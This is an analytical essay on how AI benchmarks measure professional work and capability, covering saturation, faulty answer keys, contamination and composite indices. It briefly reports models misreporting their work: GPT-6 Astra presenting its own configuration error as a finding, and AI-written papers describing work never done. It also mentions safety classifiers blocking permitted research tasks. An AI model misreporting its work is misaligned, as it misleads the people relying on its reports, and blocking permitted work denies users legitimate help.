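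Rubrics make marking more consistent, but a score based on the share of criteria met can overstate how useful the work is. As with worst-case accuracy, small chances of failure add up. If a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a contract's 20 criteria, it will meet all of them in only 36% of contracts. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best score in October 2026, at 33%.

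AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, is closer to an office job. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, and the model uses tools to search each project's files and create new ones. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes thousands of source files, including emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and large datasets. At launch, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones missed details that required combining several sources.

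The current AA-Briefcase ranking combines success on the criteria with the quality of the analysis and presentation. It turns comparisons between models into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another has an expected win rate of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with a rating of 1812. An Elo rating is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't say how many tasks a model completed or whether a client could use the results. APEX-Agents, another test of long tasks with tools, covers similar work in banking, consulting and law.

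The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from about six projects to 39.

When the two tests came out in autumn 2025, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both compare a model's work with a paid professional's. Much of the difference must come from the choice of tasks. GDPval is mostly office work with all the necessary context in the request, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include video, animation and architectural design. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much professional work AI could do.

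### Could AI do Epoch's work?

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and held them to the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if it had come from an employee. The remaining 35% of the criteria may also be harder to meet. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

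In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the report could have believed that finding. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when designing a graphic in Epoch's style. It crammed in too much information despite having many examples to follow, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

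Epoch removed one task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The result was the same with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others in November, and none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores at the time on Epoch's own index of general capability. Epoch is one small organisation whose staff study AI, so the result may not apply to other workplaces. But it is good evidence that a model can lead the general rankings and still need someone to correct its work.

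### Which jobs should a benchmark sample?

In *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject GDPval's way of choosing occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields in which the best models are worth their high price, so they chose 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law, and left out government, real estate and insurance.

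The tasks are much harder than GDPval's. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in around 2,000 files. The default time limit is eight hours.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12%, at launch in early November 2026. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where the default marking gives no partial credit. Each field has equal weight, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 15% in the other nine. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4% by late November. With 206 tasks, the standard error of that 2.9-point gap is nearly 4 points if the two models' results are independent, so their order could easily be due to chance.

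Refusals also lower some GDPx scores. Developers' safety classifiers, which block risky requests, sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment research. Those fields make up 27% of the total. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes them, and think either version could be the right one. The full ranking is more useful to a customer, who can't use an ability that the developer blocks. The narrower ranking is a better guide to ability in the remaining fields, but it doesn't measure what a model could do in the blocked fields without its filters.

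Which jobs a benchmark should cover depends on what its score is for. GDPx leaves more room to separate the strongest models and concentrates on fields where Kan and colleagues expect AI to be most valuable. GDPval is a better guide to how widely models can do office work. Despite its name, GDPval doesn't weight results by GDP. Economic data determined which 44 occupations it includes, but each supplies five of the 220 marked tasks.

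The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% on an even broader test from the University of California, Berkeley, which covered more than 50 industries.

| | Size | Standard for comparison | Top score at the date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 marked tasks | A professional's deliverable | 47.6% wins or ties (first results, September 2025) |
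| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks | Other models' work | Elo rating of 1812 (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | A freelancer's deliverable | 16.1% of projects (July 2026) |
| Epoch's October test | 11 tasks | Epoch's standard for employees | 65% of criteria (October 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks | Each task's own marking scheme | 19.3% (November 2026) |

Even two scores on the same test may not cover the same tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. But IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was involved.

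### How reliable are AI markers?

Each GDPval comparison takes an expert more than an hour, so Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If ties are ignored, markers choosing at random would agree half the time, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the model was 16 points above.

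Over many comparisons, random disagreements largely cancel out, but a consistent bias doesn't. A marker that prefers long reports will consistently favour the models that write them. Patwardhan and colleagues cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that models recognise and favour their own writing. OpenAI still recommends human experts for GDPval.

A more recent study had a similar weakness. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems and had GPT-6 Astra mark the 135 resulting papers. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine models tested, and it came first when the researchers lowered the pass mark to 90%. It may well have deserved first place, but another marker needs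 to check a ranking like this.

Developers can also train models, deliberately or not, to produce what AI graders like. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this and often misses what the user wanted. This is an opinion based on using the model, not a measurement. If it is right, AI-graded scores could rise without the work becoming more useful to clients.

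### Vague requests and costly mistakes

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks tend to favour tasks with a clear right answer because these are easier to mark. Real requests are often vaguer. GDPval's prompts contain the full context, so Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter versions that left out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. These averaged 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

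GDPval also leaves out work that requires communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. AA-Briefcase and GDPx make models search for context, but finding a fact in a file doesn't show that a model can discover when a client has asked the wrong question.

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, built a test of this skill for tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The model correctly said that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the rule requires owners to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. A good tax adviser would have warned her about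 that deadline, but the model didn't.

Most of these scores also treat minor and serious mistakes alike. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval again, about half their ratings were "acceptable but subpar". Another 29% were bad or worse, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The win rate counts each of these as one loss. The estimate of time saved leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which could outweigh many hours of saved work.

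Some newer tests penalise serious errors more heavily. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document with a material factual error such as an invented citation scores zero on the main measure. AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine tasks in business software, gives no credit if a model does something the rules prohibit. These rules make the scores more realistic. But a court can penalise a lawyer who invents a citation and can't penalise a model, so someone else has to take responsibility for the model's work.

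Taking responsibility for a model's work may require more than reading the finished document. In the Carnegie Mellon study, about 114 of the 135 papers failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because the models described work they had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the models' own logs, which a reviewer could have noticed only by comparing the two.

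## When does a benchmark score become uninformative or misleading?

A benchmark score can be a poor guide to a model's ability even when the tester follows the benchmark's rules exactly. The leading models may score too close together to tell apart, the answer key may contain mistakes, a model may have seen the questions in training, or the test setup may prevent a model from performing as well as it can.

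### Scores too close to separate

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one they took the top five scores from a public leaderboard and compared the gap between first and fifth place with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

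saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

They calculated each standard error as if the test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. The table shows how much this adjustment matters when the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%.

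| Questions in the test | Index with the square root | Index with the real number |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | below 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | below 0.01 |

When Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index using the square root of the number of questions, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. But under this method, a 1,000-question test with a three-point gap counts as saturated, even though that gap is 2.7 standard errors by the ordinary formula. When they used the actual number of questions instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands. The finding that about half are saturated is therefore a rough estimate.

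Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated: the saturated share was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Age may matter because developers keep optimising for familiar tests, or simply because older tests were written when models were weaker. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, as the table shows, but larger tests also separate models better.

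Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues count BIG-Bench Hard among the unsaturated benchmarks, even though the best models had saturated it by early 2025. This may be because some leaderboards were out of date, a limitation they acknowledge.

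A high index doesn't mean models have mastered the task. Five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1, because the formula uses only the gap between their scores.

The usual remedy for a test that is too easy is a harder one, but a stricter pass rule can also make the easy test informative again. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models on Humanity's First Exam were almost tied when scored on single tries, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to answer a question correctly on every try.

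### Wrong answer keys

If a share e of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, a model that always gives the true answer loses those marks. Its score is then

highest honest score = 1 − e

When a benchmark's answer key contains errors, a model that already gets every other question right can raise its score only by matching those errors, whether by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by memorising the key.

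For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, which would limit scores to about 93.5%. The true limit is probably a little higher, because some of the faulty questions are merely unclear or have two right answers, and a model may still pick the one marked correct. A model that scores 90% could be getting as many as 96% of the sound questions right.

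Many of the errors came from copying the questions from their original source. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. The answer key was wrong for about a third of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the original virology questions and 91% on those without errors, so anyone who used the original score to judge its biological knowledge would have badly underestimated the model.

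Gema and colleagues also stress that removing errors changes rankings. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th in virology to joint first. However, only 43 error-free questions remained, and the models in joint first place led the next group by one question, so the new order is much weaker evidence of a problem with the benchmark than the rise in scores.

Humanity's Last Exam has more errors, partly because it filtered out questions that AI models could answer. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the roughly 70,000 attempted submissions had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would have made up more than a fifth of the 13,000 left for the expert reviewers.

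The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not catch every error. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. The audit found that published research contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI had removed errors that the public reported by March 2025, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 wrong or physically impossible answers among 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning. The rate may differ for the rest of the physics section.

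Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so fewer than 1,143 questions got a new wording or answer. Their share can be estimated from the paper's test results. After the revision, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text-only questions as a whole, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions with a new wording or answer. For a gain of 38 points on those questions to produce a gain of 10 overall, they must make up about 26% of the total. The results for four other models imply the same share.

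Some of the corrections are open to dispute. In one question, one model drafts text, another accepts or rejects each piece, and the test-taker must say how often the second accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was just below 100%, to allow for tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm itself but ignores those differences. The reviewers also used AI models' answers as a check, so some answer keys may now contain mistakes that the models share.

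Even specialists can miss most of the errors in very hard questions. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that can take researchers hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, which runs it, originally had experts re-review a sample of the problems, and they found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. AI can therefore help correct benchmarks, as long as people confirm the changes. Scores from before and after such corrections are not comparable.

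### Questions that models have seen before

Contamination raises a score by adding marks for remembered answers. Suppose a model could solve a share t of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share c. Its expected score is

a = t + c(1 − t)

Contamination, where a model has memorised test answers, inflates scores most for weak models and hard tests. A model that could solve 60% of the questions on its own scores 64% if it has memorised a random tenth of the answers. The same amount of memorising adds only half a point for a model that could solve 95%.

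A developer can search its training data for the test questions, but an exact-text search will miss paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they have to look for signs that a model has seen the questions. One sign is a lower score on a private set of similar questions, which is why *Humanity's Last Exam* kept such a set. Another is agreement with wrong answer keys. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on MMLU's faulty questions as on the sound ones, which may mean they had memorised the answers. But some law questions count as faulty only because they don't mention that they are about US law, and a model could easily guess that.

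Researchers can also rebuild a test with fresh questions. *VeRA* (2026) does this for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school pupils whose problems developers often use to test models. It adds two new versions of each of the 30 problems from 2024 and the 30 from 2025, and uses programs to work out the answers. Experts checked these and 100 harder items and found no errors. Variants of the same problem share a program and could share its mistakes, so the true error rate might still be as high as 2%.

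A lower score on new versions of a benchmark's questions does not prove memorisation, because the new versions may be harder. This was one problem with GSM-Symbolic, whose new versions contained larger numbers.

Small tests also make contamination hard to detect. If a model scores about 90% on 30 original problems and 60 new ones, the gap between the two scores has to exceed roughly 13 points to stand out from chance. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but a test with only 30 problems could miss a moderate one.

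Keeping questions private is the most direct protection, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Independent researchers could audit HLE because anyone can download it. FrontierMath has only 12 public problems, so outsiders had little chance to notice its errors. Private questions can also be available to some AI developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

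### Did private tests expose open-weight models?

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or held-out answers. On the old version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one. On the new version the gap was 12 points, with China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights, and the best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude.

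One possible explanation is that open-weight models had memorised public questions and lost this advantage on private ones. If so, they should be furthest behind on the private tests. The table gives results for the five tests on which Artificial Analysis reported a score for the best open-weight model, including Kimi.

| | Questions | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
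| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | 31 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 63% | 34% | 29 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private | 72% | 45% | 27 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | 28% | 18 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | Below 67% | 67% | Open-weight model leads |

The two widest gaps are on public tests. Weighted as they are in the index, these tests account for about 7 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, also public, is the only result here that fits the memorisation explanation well, and it could equally reflect real skill at technical tasks. When Artificial Analysis removed public and saturated questions from its factual test, AA-Omniscience, the median model lost only 0.6 points.

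Harder tasks explain more of the change. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi 45%. If both models also solved the 30 easier questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set. Dropping those questions would then widen the gap from 15 points to 27 without any change in either model.

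Memorisation may still have played a part, since every developer, closed or open, can train on public questions. A better comparison would give the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty. The index changed the tasks, their difficulty and their privacy at once, so the wider gap is only weak evidence that open-weight developers had trained on the test questions.

### One model, several scores

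Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. That 23-point difference, on the same questions, was nearly twice the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Opus 5.5 came first at maximum effort, but at low effort it scored a point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model running at maximum effort.

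The extra reasoning raised the average cost of Opus 5.5 from $0.98 per task at low effort to $10.04 at maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. A customer with about a dollar to spend on each task would therefore get far better results from Sol, although Opus 5.5 has the higher top score.

The effort setting also affects scores more on some tests than on others. Across effort settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores varied by 20 points on the old index and 29 on the new one, while Sol's varied by 10 points on the old index and 20 on the new one. On a benchmark of quick factual questions, the setting might have seemed to make little difference.

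Evaluators should publish the effort setting and cost with every score, and ideally results at several settings. They should do the same for prompt wording and tools, as the ARC-AGI-3 results with and without memory features showed. A single low-effort result can't establish that a model is unable to do a task, which matters a great deal if the task is dangerous.

### Learning more from correct answers

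When every leading model answers a question correctly, the steps each took may still show which models are more capable. One model might solve a programming task directly while another tries five wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict performance on harder questions.

The researchers used past models to simulate saturation on questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. An AI judge then compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how models worked, using only correct solutions to saturated questions. From these comparisons and the known abilities of older models, the researchers predicted how well 16 newer ones would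 do on the remaining, harder questions.

The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores, which is the fivefold improvement the study reports. The typical error, measured by the square root of each figure, fell from about 1.17 to 0.51, an improvement of a little over twofold. The baseline was also easy to beat. Since all the scores on saturated questions were perfect, it assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, although new models are usually better. Within individual subjects, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

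Judging transcripts in pairs worked better than scoring each one separately or measuring features such as length. Removing the models' written reasoning raised the judge's squared error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. This could limit the method's use on closed models, whose developers often hide the reasoning. Even so, in a coding test with the reasoning removed, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

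The method failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others from the same period. The judge underrated all five reasoning models, by between 2.1 and 3.0 units on the ability scale. Removing their reasoning text roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar transcripts were only part of the problem. An evaluator relying on this method would have missed a sudden jump in ability, when a warning would have been most useful.

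## How can many benchmarks be combined into one measure?

A single benchmark covers a limited range of skills and may stop distinguishing between the best models within a year or two. Testers therefore combine many benchmarks into one index. They can choose a weight for each test and average the scores, or fit a statistical model that puts every AI model and every benchmark on the same scale. Both methods take into account how far one model outscores another, which HELM's mean win rate does not.

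### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories. The table shows the weight of each test and the model that scored highest on it at launch.

| Category | Test | Weight | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
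| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six models each led at least one test, so the overall winner depended on the weights. Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus led Astra 46% to 42% on FrontierCode but trailed 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis had dropped FrontierCode and given its 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained 1.2 points on Opus, enough to overturn a one-point lead. The totals are whole numbers, so the real lead could be anything up to two points, but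 it is small enough for a reasonable change in weights to matter.

A test with widely varying scores can affect the overall result more than its weight suggests, as with HELM's averages. GPT-6 Astra beat the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 25 points overall. Terminal-Bench-Science, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek 13%, accounts for 7.5 of those points. FrontierCode has the same weight, but the scores were closer, at 42% and 28%, so it accounts for only 2.1.

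Some results need converting before they can go into an average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the conversion:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500)/2000, kept between 0 and 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which contributes 9.8 of a possible 15 index points. A 100-point Elo lead adds 0.75 index points. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same lead would add twice as much, as long as both ratings stayed within the range.

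Weighting AA-Omniscience involves a different kind of judgement, about how much to penalise wrong answers. Of its 15% weight in the index, 10% goes to accuracy and 5% to avoiding wrong answers, measured as one minus the hallucination rate. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know, with 46% accuracy and a 100% hallucination rate, gets 4.6 index points. A model that always admits when it doesn't know, with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of zero, gets 9.0. If accuracy had the full 15%, the guessing model would score higher, 6.9 to 6.0.

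These choices are open to dispute, but they are public, so anyone can recalculate the index with other weights. Comparing models over time is a more serious problem. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, the highest on version 4.1.1. The leader on version 5 in October scored only 58 because the tests had changed. For trends, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses a separate Progress Index based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together.

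### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A similar method underlies the best-known fitted scale, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They started from the idea that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line as its capability grows, except when a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy. It then stays near 0% or 100%. Smoothing the corners of that line gives an S-shaped curve:

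score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark's curve. It is high if the questions are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score, and low if their difficulty varies a lot.

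Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. For GPT-5, the number inside the function is 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) = 1.95, which gives an expected score of about 88%. For GPT-4, it is 3 × (1.60 − 2.0) = −1.2, which gives about 23%. The table compares these scores with those on an easier benchmark that has the same slope.

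| | Capability | Expected score if D = 2.0 | Expected score if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 99.96% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% | 99.2% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 64 points on the first benchmark and less than one point on the second. On a test of 198 questions, the second gap would be fewer than two questions. In the equation, saturation means that both models are on the flat part of the curve, even though they still differ in capability.

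The equation also lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose GPT-5 scores 88% on the benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and 5% on a new one with the same slope. Solving the equation for D gives the new benchmark a difficulty of about 3.6. If a later model then scores 50% on the new benchmark, its capability is about 3.6, nearly one unit above GPT-5's, even though nobody ran it on the old benchmark.

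No benchmark's difficulty or slope is known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' capabilities. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three scores or fewer. A program adjusted the estimates until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

The predictions were good for benchmarks with many scores. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks were less reliable because most models scored close to zero on them, which left little information about where the curve would start to rise. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

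A fitted scale depends on which tests go into it. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters them separately, it counts about twice as much, although the questions are the same. Standard item response theory avoids this by using the answers to individual questions, but those answers are often unpublished.

Developers could also inflate their models' capability estimates by training for well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks they had not. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also indirect, because a developer can report a benchmark without training for it.

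### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all the slopes are halved. In the example above, 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) would become 1.5 × (5.30 − 4.0), and both equal 1.95.

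Ho and colleagues therefore chose WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, as the reference benchmark and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A capability of 0 means an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, not a total lack of ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation with more convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other model follows from those two. With the capabilities from Ho and colleagues, the conversion is approximately

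ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81)

where 1.81 is the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125. GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 20% more capable than GPT-4, just as 12°C isn't 20% hotter than 10°C.

Epoch AI says the index now combines 41 benchmarks and scores only models with results on at least four. Some results come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, so Epoch AI balances them with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, so an AI model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

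An ECI value is easier to understand as a set of benchmark scores. The next table uses results that Epoch AI published in 2025 for three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school problems), OTIS Mock AIME (an imitation of a competition for strong pupils) and FrontierMath.

| | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
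| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

No single test covers the whole range of model ability. GSM8K separates Llama 2 from GPT-4 but leaves little room to measure improvement beyond GPT-4. The competition problems barely separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but clearly separate both from GPT-5.

Two models with the same ECI can have quite different scores on individual benchmarks. GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at particular reasoning settings, both had an ECI of 139.2. GPT-5 nano scored 74% on OTIS Mock AIME and 7% on FrontierMath, while Claude scored 58% and 3%. Chance may explain some of the difference, but Claude models of that period also had a recognisable pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

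### Is general capability one thing?

The equation assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, so a model with a higher number should be expected to score higher on every benchmark. Real results come fairly close to this. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

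Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation a single number can capture. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. With a mathematics test and a coding test on comparable scales, and a positive correlation of r between them, that sum weights the two equally and captures this share of the variation:

(1 + r)/2

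The sum captures all of the variation in scores if the tests always agree (r = 1), and half if they are unrelated. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. With two tests, it is the difference between the scores, which shows whether a model is relatively better at mathematics or at coding.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness",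 and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared actual scores with their equation's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. These differences fit the companies' priorities at the time, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding.

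The correlation between tests may also make capability look more unified than it is. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both chemistry and coding, which makes the two tests correlate even if the skills have little to do with each other.

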